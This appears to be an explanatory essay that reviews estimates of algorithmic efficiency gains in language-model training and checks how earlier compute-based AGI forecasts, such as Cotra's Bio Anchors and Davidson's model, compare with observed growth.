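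The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months (95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months), an efficiency gain of nearly 3× a year (1.8× to 5.3×). Epoch AI later widened the yearly interval to between 1.5× and 64× using updated data. Compute still contributed more to progress than algorithms did, rising by about seven orders of magnitude over the period while algorithmic efficiency rose by a little over four.

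The 2024 estimate covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out later training that makes a model follow instructions or reason. It also assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. This assumption matters a great deal for forecasting, but Ho and colleagues couldn't tell from their data whether it was right, because versions of the formula without it predicted held-out results almost as well.

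### Separating algorithms from compute

Compute and algorithmic efficiency have both grown steadily, so it is hard to tell which caused an improvement. If each year's models use five times as much compute as the last year's, along with somewhat better methods, the release year and the logarithm of compute rise together. A statistical fit could then attribute the whole gain to either one. Researchers can separate the two effects only by using models that break the pattern, such as a small model trained recently or a large one trained long ago.

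Those exceptions may mislead too, because developers choose how much compute to use. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that Ho and colleagues' formula treats all developers in a given year as having equally good methods. But some have better methods than others, and they probably know this from small experiments before they choose the size of the final run.

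This could bias the estimate in either direction. A developer with unusually good methods might invest more in a large run, and the fit would then wrongly attribute some of the methods' effect to compute. Or the developer might decide it can beat its competitors with a modest run and save money. Some small runs would then do surprisingly well, so compute would look less useful than it is and algorithmic progress would look faster than it is.

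Whitfill found a hint of the second bias in the exponent that describes how quickly loss falls as training text increases. This exponent is about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit, but about 0.37 in experiments that vary the amount of text while holding the method fixed. Estimating the rate of algorithmic progress involves dividing by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too low would make the rate nine times too high. Because the rate is logarithmic, a ninefold correction would turn 3× a year into 1.13×. Whitfill treats this as a rough first pass, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data.

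Whitfill also simulated the problem, using the real dates and dataset sizes but invented differences in method. In the simulation, the true rate was 45% a year, but the fit gave 16.5% when better methods were correlated with larger datasets and 93% when they were correlated with smaller ones (a correlation of 0.5 in both cases). The exact numbers depend on how much the invented methods vary, but the simulation shows the bias can be large.

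One way to reduce the bias is to measure the effect of compute within a family of models that share a training recipe. Ho and colleagues did this with three Llama families in the later *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They subtracted the effect of compute growth from the progress at the frontier and attributed the rest to algorithms. The formula is

yearly efficiency gain = e^(b/k)

where k is the capability gained when compute rises by a factor of e, about 2.7, and b is the yearly gain in capability left over after accounting for compute. With the averages k = 0.168 and b = 0.297, the gain is about 6× a year.

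The result is very sensitive to k. The gain is 4× a year with Llama 2's k of 0.20 and 20× with Llama 3.1's k of 0.12. A lower k means that algorithms account for more of the progress and that each unit of that progress is equivalent to more compute. Allowing for uncertainty within each family, the range is 1× to 50×, and three families from one developer are too few to narrow it.

### Tracing the gains to particular inventions

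Controlled experiments avoid Whitfill's problem because the researchers set both the compute and the method. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used such experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* to look for the inventions behind the 2024 estimate, which they put at a total gain of 22,000× between 2012 and 2023.

They began with ablations, which change or remove one component of a system to see how much it contributes. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one modern component at a time for an older one, and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3. That loss is equivalent to guessing among about 200 equally likely tokens, so these were very weak models.

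Most of the components made little difference. The largest gain, 1.87×, came from rescaling the numbers inside the network before each main step instead of after it. A better rule for adjusting the weights gave 1.67×, and a better way to represent the order of words gave 1.44×. A newer activation function, the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input, gave 1.17×. Different schedules for how strongly to adjust the weights during training changed the result by less than 5%.

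The separate gains also didn't multiply when the changes were combined. Gundlach and colleagues compared the modern transformer with a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, the leading design for language before the transformer. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward, while a transformer can compare each token directly with all the earlier ones. Multiplying the separate gains gives a prediction that the modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but it was measured at 7.9 times. For the four changes made since the first transformers, the predicted gain was 3.55 times and the measured gain was 1.33 times.

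A likely reason is that developers choose components to work together. An old component may do worse in a modern network than in the one it was designed for, so swapping it in can exaggerate the benefit of its modern replacement. Multiplying published gains would therefore overestimate total progress.

Some inventions were too hard to test on such small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from earlier research: about 2× for mixture-of-experts designs, 3× for better training text and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. With these included, the total was 76×, which left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

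### Gains that grow with compute

The proposed explanation for the missing factor is that some inventions save a larger proportion of compute in larger training runs. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, the largest with 29 million parameters. They subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the lowest possible loss, from each loss and fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute. The modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as efficient at a loss of 4.4, which takes more compute to reach.

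They also trained an early version of the transformer, without the four later changes. Its curve had almost the same slope as the modern one, so the later changes gave a similar gain at every scale. The slope differed much more between the LSTM and either transformer.

The fitted curves show how a single invention can be worth little to one developer and a great deal to another. If C is training compute in FLOP, they are

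early transformer: loss above floor = 74.9 / C^0.089

LSTM: loss above floor = 39.7 / C^0.067

The gain is the compute an LSTM would need to match the transformer, divided by the compute the transformer used. Setting the two losses equal gives

gain ≈ 7.7 × 10^-5 × C^0.328

where C is the transformer's compute.

| Transformer's training compute (FLOP) | Loss above floor | LSTM compute for the same loss (FLOP) | Gain |
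|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 3.46 | 6.5 × 10^15 | 6.5× |
| 10^17 | 2.30 | 2.9 × 10^18 | 29× |
| 10^19 | 1.53 | 1.3 × 10^21 | 130× |
| 10^22 | 0.83 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1,300× |

A developer that switched from LSTMs to the transformer would get a one-time gain of 29× if it stayed at 10^17 FLOP. If it instead scaled up to 10^22 FLOP, the gain would grow to 1,300× without any further invention. An analyst comparing its new models with old LSTMs would record that increase as years of algorithmic progress.

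The second invention of this kind is the better balance between model size and amount of training text that Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022. The 2020 rule it replaced is nearly right for the small models its inventors tested, but increasingly wrong for larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, for a typical notable model in 2023, trained with about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the correction was equivalent to 3.7× more compute. Ho and colleagues earlier calculated a gain of 2× to 4× for the largest models of their time. The real gain may have been smaller, because nobody knows how many developers had followed the old rule closely.

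At that 2023 level, Gundlach and colleagues can reconstruct a total gain of 3,360×. Switching from LSTMs to transformers scaled by the 2020 rule accounts for 352×, the corrected balance for 3.7×, and everything else they included for 2.6×. Because gains multiply, they compare logarithms, and the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of this total. The remaining factor of 6.5 needed to reach 22,000× could come from better data, better tokenization or many small improvements.

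If this is right, the measured speed of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, all built the same way. The series improves in efficiency by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary transformers, because it is always about 2× as efficient as they are. A forecaster who took the 63% as a sign of continuing invention would wrongly expect the improvement to go on after compute stopped growing.

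The study's main weakness is extrapolation. Its largest transformer, with 29 million parameters and 40 training tokens per parameter, took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figures depend on extending the curves by almost five orders of magnitude. Only the first two rows of the table above are in or near the range of the experiments. The total is also very sensitive to the slopes. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM and transformer slopes by up to 25% either way, holding the LSTM's loss at 10^16 FLOP to its measured value, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×.

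The LSTM's slope is less certain than the transformer's. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers but gave up on LSTMs before doing the same for them, so a well-tuned large LSTM might do better than the curve predicts. In an earlier paper, Sanderson and colleagues estimated the transformer's advantage at 20× to 50× at around 10^19 FLOP, well below the 130× in the table. On the other hand, the models processed only 128 tokens at a time, and longer passages would probably have favored the transformer.

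Epoch AI finds the argument for scale dependence persuasive but the evidence thin, and notes that the effect might change with scale, which seems fair. Scale dependence is well supported over the measured range, because the advantage grew almost fourfold between two levels of loss that the researchers reached or nearly reached. The 88% figure is much less certain, though the two changes accounted for most of the total in all the researchers' sensitivity tests.

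### Did researchers find large-scale methods because they were scaling?

An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) offers another reading of the same results. Forecasters usually assume that

capability = A × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme case in which good algorithms need matching compute:

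capability = min(A, T) × T

The second formula uses the smaller of A and T. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 has no effect. If T then also rises to 1,000, capability rises to 1,000,000. If this formula were right, researchers with a fixed stock of chips would soon stop making progress, no matter how good their ideas were.

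But the historical record can't show that we live in such a world. Compute grew quickly throughout the period, so researchers had good reason to look for methods that work well in large runs, and they had the hardware to test them. If compute had been fixed, they might have looked for methods that get more out of small runs, as many university researchers already do. Economists call this directed technical change, in which incentives shape what people invent. If this is right, a long chip shortage would slow algorithmic progress at first, and research would then shift toward methods suited to the chips available.

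Of the two inventions in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, the 2022 correction fits this reading well, because the old rule caused little waste until developers began training large models. The transformer fits less well. It was already several times as efficient as an LSTM in tiny runs, so researchers would have wanted it even if they had never expected more compute. Two cases can't settle the question, and nobody has observed leading researchers working with a fixed amount of compute for a long period.

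### Experiments as a second link to hardware

Developing better algorithms also depends on hardware because researchers need it to test ideas. OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax each spend more than three quarters of their research compute budget on work other than final training runs. To estimate the share spent on final runs, Denain and Wu converted the training compute of each released model into dollars, using a range of rental prices and chip efficiencies, and divided by the company's total spending on research compute.

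MiniMax's share is the highest of the three in large part because of one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, its share would be about 12%, close to the shares of the other two companies, even though the two Chinese companies spent only $141 million and $216 million on research compute, a small fraction of OpenAI's budget.

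MiniMax may have avoided some experiments by copying from Claude. Anthropic says the company extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. But according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, smaller developers such as MiniMax still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so borrowing ideas doesn't remove the need to test them.

Many experiments also have to be large, because small ones can give misleading results. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Conversely, training a model to reason would probably have been a waste of effort with GPT-2, and became valuable only once models were much more capable.

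If chips become scarce, a developer can keep scaling up its final training runs by cutting back on experiments. Suppose the final run uses 10% of research compute, and its compute grows 5× a year while total research compute grows 3×. The final run's share would rise to 17% after one year, 28% after two, 46% after three and 77% after four. Growth in the compute left for everything else would fall from 2.8× in the first year to 1.3× in the fourth. Anyone who watched only the largest training runs would see no slowdown until the share neared 100%, although the shortage would already be hampering research.

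The shortage of experimental compute would slow algorithmic progress less if more researchers could make up for it. Cunningham and colleagues measure research effort by averaging the growth of its inputs, weighted by what developers spend on each. If researchers and experiments each took half of the budget, and the number of researchers tripled in a year while experimental compute grew only 1.3×, effort would grow about 2× instead of 3×. In their rough calibration, algorithmic efficiency grows at about the same rate as effort, so its growth would also slow from 3× to about 2×.

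This calculation assumes that more researchers can partly replace missing compute. Progress would be slower than 2× if they can't because each new idea needs a large test, but it would hardly slow if they can easily find tests that need less compute. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how well researchers can replace compute from how developers responded to changes in the relative cost of the two, but their results were inconclusive, according to Cunningham and colleagues. This could also change as AI systems take over more of the research. Some of the compute outside final runs goes into synthetic data and unreleased models, so developers could cut part of it without testing fewer ideas.

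### Better data and later training

New network designs can't easily explain the highest estimates of algorithmic progress. At 10× a year, Epoch AI's best guess, efficiency would have risen a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, two models that are not very different in design. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the improvement comes from training text. Developers once used web pages almost unchanged, but they now filter them heavily, add text written by other models, and spend billions of dollars on material from specialist companies.

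Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea by pairing training recipes with public collections of text, both from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on many of the pairs, using up to 10^19 FLOP each, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At the largest budget, moving from 2019 text to 2025 text cut the compute needed to reach the same scores by a factor of 12. Moving from GPT-2's recipe to that of OLMo 2, a recent open model, cut it by a factor of 3.7.

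Together, the two changes gave a gain of about 1.57× a year, or 15× over six years, which is less than the 44× expected from multiplying their separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues found the same kind of shortfall among network components, though the two teams measured performance differently.

The relative importance of data and design may be different at the frontier. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little capacity, so it benefits greatly from carefully chosen text, whereas a large one can learn from much more text of mixed quality. Strict filtering can even hurt a large model by leaving too little text. They also think better designs mattered mainly because they made very large runs possible. Without them, training on huge numbers of chips would have been unstable or impossibly slow. Measurements of compute saved in small runs miss this benefit, which is another example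 of how algorithms and hardware depend on each other.

Progress from better data seems to depend less on the size of the final training run than progress from the transformer did. Epoch AI noted in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than designs whose gains depend on scale. But producing better data often requires hardware outside the final run. DistilBERT, a small language model distilled from the larger BERT in 2019, kept 97% of BERT's performance while using about 3% of its training compute. That 3% excludes the compute developers had already used to train BERT, so part of the apparent efficiency gain comes from that earlier compute.

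Post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, has brought further gains. Research collected by Epoch AI suggests that individual post-training methods often improve a model as much as 5 to 30 times more pretraining compute would. On difficult science and mathematics questions, the gain from the first reasoning models was equivalent to about 10 times more pretraining compute. A yearly rate is harder to estimate because developers publish little about the compute they use for post-training. Anthropic has given an informal figure of 3× a year without explaining how it was calculated.

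Aaron Scher's 2025 estimate, also in Epoch AI's collection, is among the highest.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Pretraining up to 10^19 FLOP, 2019 to 2025 | 1.57× | 1.49× to 1.65× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, reconstructed for rising compute, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1× | Total of 485× to 35,860× |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | About 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
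| Whitfill and colleagues | Mostly pretraining | 3.5× | 2× to 40× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Mostly pretraining, scored on 38 tests | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| Scher | Mostly pretraining | 20× | 2× to 200× |

The two lowest estimates come from controlled experiments, and the others mostly from records of released models. Part of the gap is probably real, since the experiments used small models and left out post-training and many new sources of data. Part of it may come from the bias Whitfill described. Patel and Han's narrow range accounts only for noise in their tests, not for uncertainty about larger models.

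The most helpful experiment would be to train old and new designs on old and new data at near-frontier scale, but nobody has done this yet. It would be expensive because the old methods are less efficient. Based on the fitted curves above, an LSTM would need about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, over 20 times Chinchilla's training compute, to match a transformer trained with 10^22 FLOP.

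## How accurate were earlier forecasts based on computing power?

People have been predicting AI progress from computing power for almost forty years, and some of the dates they predicted have now passed. Cotra's Bio Anchors is the most useful forecast to check because Cotra gave a separate assumption for each input.

### Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg

Early forecasters estimated how many operations per second the human brain performs and then worked out when computers would match it. In 1988, Hans Moravec put the brain at about 10^13 operations per second and expected AGI around 2010. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, used a figure of about 2 × 10^16. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, reasoned similarly. According to AI Futures Project, in about 2000 Kurzweil and Legg each predicted AGI for the late 2020s, and in 1999 Moravec moved his forecast to 2040.

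Moravec's first date was clearly too early because he left out training. A computer as fast as a brain still needs a program, and producing that program by training takes far more computation than running it. Slow hardware wasn't the reason, since a single H100 has a peak speed about 100 times Moravec's figure for the brain, and 20 of them match Kurzweil's figure.

Kurzweil's and Legg's dates haven't passed, and they look much more plausible now than they did in 2000. The AI Futures Project thinks this method has a surprisingly good record compared with what most people expected at the time. But three forecasts are a small sample, and people are more likely to remember forecasters whose dates still look reasonable.

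### The anchors in Bio Anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) addressed the missing step by estimating the cost of training a model comparable to the brain. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, had asked Cotra for a report on when human-level AI would arrive. Cotra shared a draft in July 2020.

The forecast is for the year when some developer could afford to train a single model capable of transforming the world. In a 2021 podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra described that date as a proxy for the arrival of transformative AI, which might come earlier or later.

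Nobody knew how much compute such a model would need, so Cotra used six hypotheses, or "anchors", all expressed in FLOP and assuming 2020 algorithms. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* gives their definitions.

| Anchor | What determines the compute requirement |
|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in a human brain from birth to age 32, raised about 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, short horizon | A model somewhat larger than the brain that gets feedback within seconds or minutes |
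| Neural network, medium horizon | The same model with slower feedback |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same model with feedback after as long as several years |
| Genome | A model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and slow feedback |
| Evolution | All computation in animal brains since the first neurons |

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to calculate. Cotra's central estimate for the brain was 10^15 FLOP per second, and 32 years is about 10^9 seconds, so a lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 FLOP. Cotra thought it unlikely that developers could match the brain's efficiency, so the anchor includes an extra factor of 1,000, which brings the total to about 10^27 FLOP.

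Cotra put the most weight on the three neural network anchors, which use the formula

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model does in each second of its own experience. Cotra set it at 10^16 FLOP, ten times the estimate for the brain, to allow for less efficient design. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of examples needed to train a model of that size. K and α come from experiments on existing networks.

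To estimate the number of parameters, P, Cotra noted that networks usually do 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter in each pass over an input. Cotra judged from how often synapses fire and how fast people speak and react that 0.1 to 10 passes a second would be enough. Multiplying these ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. Cotra chose about 30, which gives roughly 3 × 10^14 parameters, more than 4,000 times as many as Chinchilla has.

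H is the effective horizon length, meaning how long the model has to work before the training process can measure whether a change to its weights helped. A language model that predicts the next word gets this feedback immediately, but for a model that plans research projects it might take months. Since training compute is proportional to H, a horizon of one month requires about 260,000 times as much compute as one of ten seconds. Cotra called H the biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. Depending on H, the median compute requirement ranged from about 10^31 to about 10^38 FLOP.

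Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, wrote in *Forecasting transformative AI* that technical reviewers of the report also found this the most contentious part. He gave the example of an essay. A model that has learned to write a good next sentence can produce a whole essay by doing so repeatedly, without training on the longer task. If most valuable work can be divided this way, the short horizon is the right one.

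Cotra gave the six anchors a combined weight of 90% and left 10% for the possibility that all of them were too low. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that the resulting distribution gave meaningful probability to every value from 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP.

### Cotra's growth assumptions

Cotra spent much less time on how quickly developers would reach these levels. She forecast that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. Spending would then double every two years until 2040, after which growth would slow until spending reached a cap of 1% of the largest economy's output.

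Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years. This was a compromise between Moore's law, with a doubling every one to two years, and the slower pace from 2008 to 2018, when FLOP per dollar took three to four years to double.

Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress started from Hernandez and Brown's finding that the required compute halved every 16 months, but assumed slower progress. Tom Davidson, in a later report for Open Philanthropy, puts Cotra's halving time at 2.5 years. Cotra reasoned that researchers could optimize directly for a narrow test such as ImageNet, but not for a transformative task that no model could yet do. Such a task might also require progress on several separate problems, such as vision, language and movement. Cotra admitted spending "the least time thinking about algorithmic progress" of the four main inputs.

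Together, these assumptions imply that effective compute grows about 2.5× a year. The resulting median forecast was about 2050, although later accounts put it as late as 2055. Karnofsky reports a probability of more than 10% by 2036 and about 80% by 2100.

Cotra's forecast of physical compute has held up well so far, judging by the training runs with public estimates. In her report's spreadsheet template, a dollar buys 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025, so a $1 billion run would use 4 × 10^26. Grok 4, the largest known run as of July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26. Extending the forecast to September 2026 gives about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, slightly above the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

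Part of this accuracy was luck. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* had argued that $1 billion was too high for 2025, and Epoch AI's price figures suggest that Grok 4's training compute cost closer to $600 million. But a dollar bought about twice as much computation as Cotra had expected, so the two errors roughly cancelled out.

### What Davidson's model added

Davidson's 2023 report kept Cotra's estimates of the compute requirement but changed the account of how developers would reach it. In Davidson's model, AI takes over work gradually and speeds up its own development. In the best-guess scenario, an AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, requires 10^32 effective FLOP, and one that could do all of them requires 10^36.

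If AI takes over half the tasks in chip research, for example, people can concentrate on the other half, which at least doubles the work done in a year. Chips then improve faster, which allows larger training runs and more automation. The same happens in software research. AI also makes the economy grow faster, so developers have more money to spend on training.

Davidson also linked technical progress to research spending. In historical data, each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research had produced about five doublings of FLOP per dollar, while each doubling for software research had produced about 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency. Davidson also assumed that investors would "wake up" once AI could readily automate about 6% of tasks, after which the largest training run's share of the world's chips would triple each year until it reached a limit.

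Davidson's simulations drew the uncertain inputs at random 10,000 times. The median year for AI that could automate all cognitive tasks was 2043, ten years before Davidson's figure for Bio Anchors. One run in ten reached that point before 2030, and at least one in ten had not reached it by 2100. Davidson attributed about six years of the difference to AI speeding up its own development and two to faster growth in spending. The gap depends on the compute requirement:

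| Compute requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Bio Anchors date | Davidson's date |
|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10^36 | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10^39 | 2062 | 2050 |

Later accounts often give 2040 as the model's original prediction, probably because Davidson's model also allows developers to make up for a smaller training run by giving the AI longer to think. Including this option brought the best-guess date forward by about five years.

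Davidson kept Cotra's slow rate of algorithmic progress and called it a conservative choice. Davidson wrote that a faster rate would bring AGI two to five years closer.

### Assumed and observed growth

In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's newer measurements into Davidson's model. Scott Alexander drew on Crox's work in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 blog post on Astral Codex Ten about why Cotra's date now looks about twenty years too late.

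| Input | Cotra's assumption, per year | Davidson's assumption, per year | Observed, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 1.4× | World chip spending 1.3×, plus a rising share for the largest run | 2.5× (Crox) |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3× | 1.3× at first | 1.35× to 1.6× (Crox) |
| Physical training compute | 1.9× | About 3.7× after the "wake up", later 1.8× | 3.6× (Alexander), 4× to 5× (Crox) |
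| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3× | 1.3× to 1.4× | 3× (both) |
| Effective compute | 2.5× | About 5× after the "wake up", later 2.5× | 10.7× (Alexander), 12× (Crox) |

Neither Cotra nor Davidson allowed for longer training runs, which are one reason physical compute grew faster than spending and chip prices alone can explain.

The two reviews largely agree on what happened. Both use 3× a year for algorithmic progress, but Alexander uses 3.6× for physical compute and Crox uses about 4×. They disagree about what the forecasters had expected. Crox gives 2.5× a year for effective compute in Davidson's original model, while Alexander gives 3.6× for both forecasts. Cotra's own inputs multiply to 2.5×, which supports Crox's figure. Alexander also gives 3.6× as the observed growth of physical compute, so he seems to have mistakenly used that number as the expected growth of effective compute. The forecasts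 therefore missed by more than Alexander suggested, because the actual annual growth factor was nearly five times the expected one, rather than three times.

Even the 2.5× figure simplifies Davidson's model. Davidson predicted that physical compute would grow much faster once investors noticed AI's potential, at a rate very close to the one Alexander reports, but expected this investment boom to come later than it did.

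### Which error mattered most

The basic formula can show how much each error moved the forecast date. This calculation uses a requirement of 10^36 FLOP, for which Davidson gives a Bio Anchors date of 2050. It starts from Cotra's figure of 4 × 10^26 FLOP for 2025 and counts algorithmic gains from 2020.

| Inputs | Year effective compute reaches 10^36 FLOP |
|---|---|
| Cotra's original inputs | 2047 |
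| Algorithms at 1.7× a year, as in Hernandez and Brown | 2041 |
| Algorithms at 3× a year | 2034 |
| Physical compute at 4× a year from 2025 | 2037 |
| Algorithms at 3× and physical compute at 4× | 2031 |

The first result is three years earlier than Davidson's because the formula ignores the slowdown in spending after 2040. Cotra assumed slower progress than Hernandez and Brown had measured, which accounts for about six years. Using 3× instead brings the date forward by another seven years.

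Correcting physical compute alone gives an unrealistic result, though it appears to matter almost as much. The largest training run would have to grow about 20 million-fold between 2025 and 2037, and at Cotra's rate of price decline, the 2037 run would cost several times the world's annual output. Algorithmic progress was therefore the most important error in the growth assumptions, as Alexander concluded. Even the 2031 date requires a run of about 3 × 10^30 FLOP, 16 times what Epoch AI thought electricity supplies would allow by 2030.

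Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 once it uses Epoch AI's numbers, but Crox's own account involves several changes. Faster growth in compute and algorithms alone moved the date from 2040 to late 2034. Lowering the compute requirement from 10^36 to about 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP alone moved it to 2032. Both changes together moved it to late 2028. Crox then allowed for slower growth as training became more expensive, and ended up with a mean of 2030 and a conservative scenario of 2035.

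The lower requirement came from a judgment about what AI could already do. Crox assumed that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks and had taken around 10^27 effective FLOP to train. Crox then used Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% automation would take a millionfold increase in effective compute to calculate how much more was needed. Crox acknowledged that the 2.5% figure was hard to base on evidence and considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible.

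Nobody can yet confirm the corrected dates, because AGI has not arrived. Alexander finds it encouraging that 2030 matches what many people now expect. That agreement is weak evidence, because many current forecasters use the same Epoch AI data as the model and so are not independent of it.

The correction also depends on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. With Cotra's assumptions about physical compute and a requirement of 10^36, Patel and Han's rate of 1.57× a year gives 2043, while Epoch AI's best guess of 10× gives 2028. If the controlled experiments on small models are closer to the truth, Cotra's original assumption was much less wrong than it now appears.

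### Yudkowsky's criticism and the reply

Some critics had rejected the whole approach before this evidence came in. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, published a critique in 2021, written as an imaginary dialogue. Karnofsky quotes it at length in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*.

Yudkowsky's main objection was that a brain and an AI use computation so differently that the amount one needs is a poor guide to the amount the other needs. Moravec had made this mistake, and Yudkowsky thought Cotra had repeated it with more parameters. The first AGI might not have the properties that Cotra estimated. For instance, one of its major components might not be a neural network. Yudkowsky expected researchers to reach AGI by some method that Cotra's calculation didn't describe.

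Karnofsky replied that the calculation still works as a soft upper bound on when AGI will arrive. If training a brain-sized model by brute force becomes affordable in some year, developers will probably have done it by then or found a cheaper way. A new method would therefore make AGI arrive earlier than the forecast. Karnofsky had already made this argument on the blog Cold Takes, and Cotra's report contains a version of it.

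Yudkowsky answered that there is no upper bound if the brute-force method doesn't work at all. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT model would stop improving at roughly the level people then expected of GPT-4. That now looks too pessimistic, because the best scores of non-reasoning models kept rising after GPT-4. However, nobody has tested the prediction at the scale he described, a model as large as the human brain.

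Reasoning models are harder to classify. Alexander sees them as a useful change but not the kind of new paradigm Yudkowsky had in mind. One critic of the retrospective disagreed, arguing that they changed the relationship between compute and ability that Cotra's forecast depended on. Reasoning models did speed up progress, but they build on the same large neural networks trained on text, so they only partly support Yudkowsky's argument.

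Karnofsky defends 2050 as an upper bound. That is consistent with AGI arriving in 2030, but it would have been little help to someone deciding whether to prepare for AGI in the 2030s. Cotra considered reasons the dates might be too late and reasons they might be too early, and concluded that readers should treat them as a rough central estimate rather than purely as a bound. Cotra expected the model to overstate the chance of transformative AI in the first few years, when data or testing could still hold developers back, and to understate it by 2075.

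Yudkowsky also pointed out that 2050 was thirty years away. The writer Charles Platt had joked that AI forecasters always put human-level AI thirty years in the future, which suggests that they adjust their assumptions until the answer feels reasonable. Karnofsky answered that past forecasts don't closely fit this pattern, and that several people had used Cotra's analysis to reach medians of 15 years or less. Those shorter medians weaken the charge that the method always leads to thirty years, but they also show that the framework allows a wide range of answers.

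### Moore's law and missing uncertainty

The blogger nostalgebraist objected that the model was mostly a complicated way of assuming that Moore's law would continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper for long enough, the amount required by even the most extreme anchor eventually becomes affordable. Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions, and that AGI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's law breaks down.

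The objection was stronger against Cotra's original inputs than Alexander acknowledges. If chip prices had stopped falling in 2025, spending would have reached Cotra's cap and the date for 10^36 FLOP would have moved from 2047 into the 2070s. With algorithms improving 3× a year, the same price freeze delays the date only from 2034 to 2036. Nostalgebraist had also noticed that the algorithmic forecast relied on a single paper about image recognition, but treated this as a secondary problem, although it turned out to matter more.

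*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* also argued that the price forecast was too optimistic, and predicted that prices would halve every three to four years or more slowly. But Epoch AI's long-run estimates, that computing power per dollar grows 1.3× to 1.5× a year, support Cotra's figure or a faster decline.

The comment's second criticism, which has held up better, was that Cotra gave a wide range for the compute requirement but single numbers for the growth rates, so the final probabilities left out uncertainty about growth. The commenter expected that including it would widen the distribution and make the median later. One reader replied that more uncertainty would also raise the chance of AGI before 2030. That possibility deserved more attention, since Alexander notes that the original model gave less than a 10% chance of AGI arriving as early as today's typical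 forecast.

Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organization Apollo Research, also criticized the use of fixed growth rates. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, he changed the inputs to Cotra's model, for example by assuming faster algorithmic progress, and found that transformative AI was most likely to arrive between 2025 and 2040. Cotra's own median estimate had moved to 2040 by 2022.

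### Was the compute requirement the real failure?

A critic replying to Alexander in 2026 argued that the real failure was in estimating how much compute AGI needs. The critic considered this the hard part of the forecast, and extending trends in chips and spending relatively easy. Averaging several anchors helps only if each is a reasonable attempt at the right answer. The critic doubted that the evolution anchor was, because most of its computation took place in nematodes, or tiny worms. Later forecasters kept Cotra's framework but replaced the biological estimates with their own, which the critic took as further evidence that the anchors had contributed little.

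Alexander defends the forecast by arguing that the extreme anchors cancelled out. Removing every anchor except the one for a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the date. The average therefore wasn't sensitive to the strangest anchors, but the remaining one could still have been wrong.

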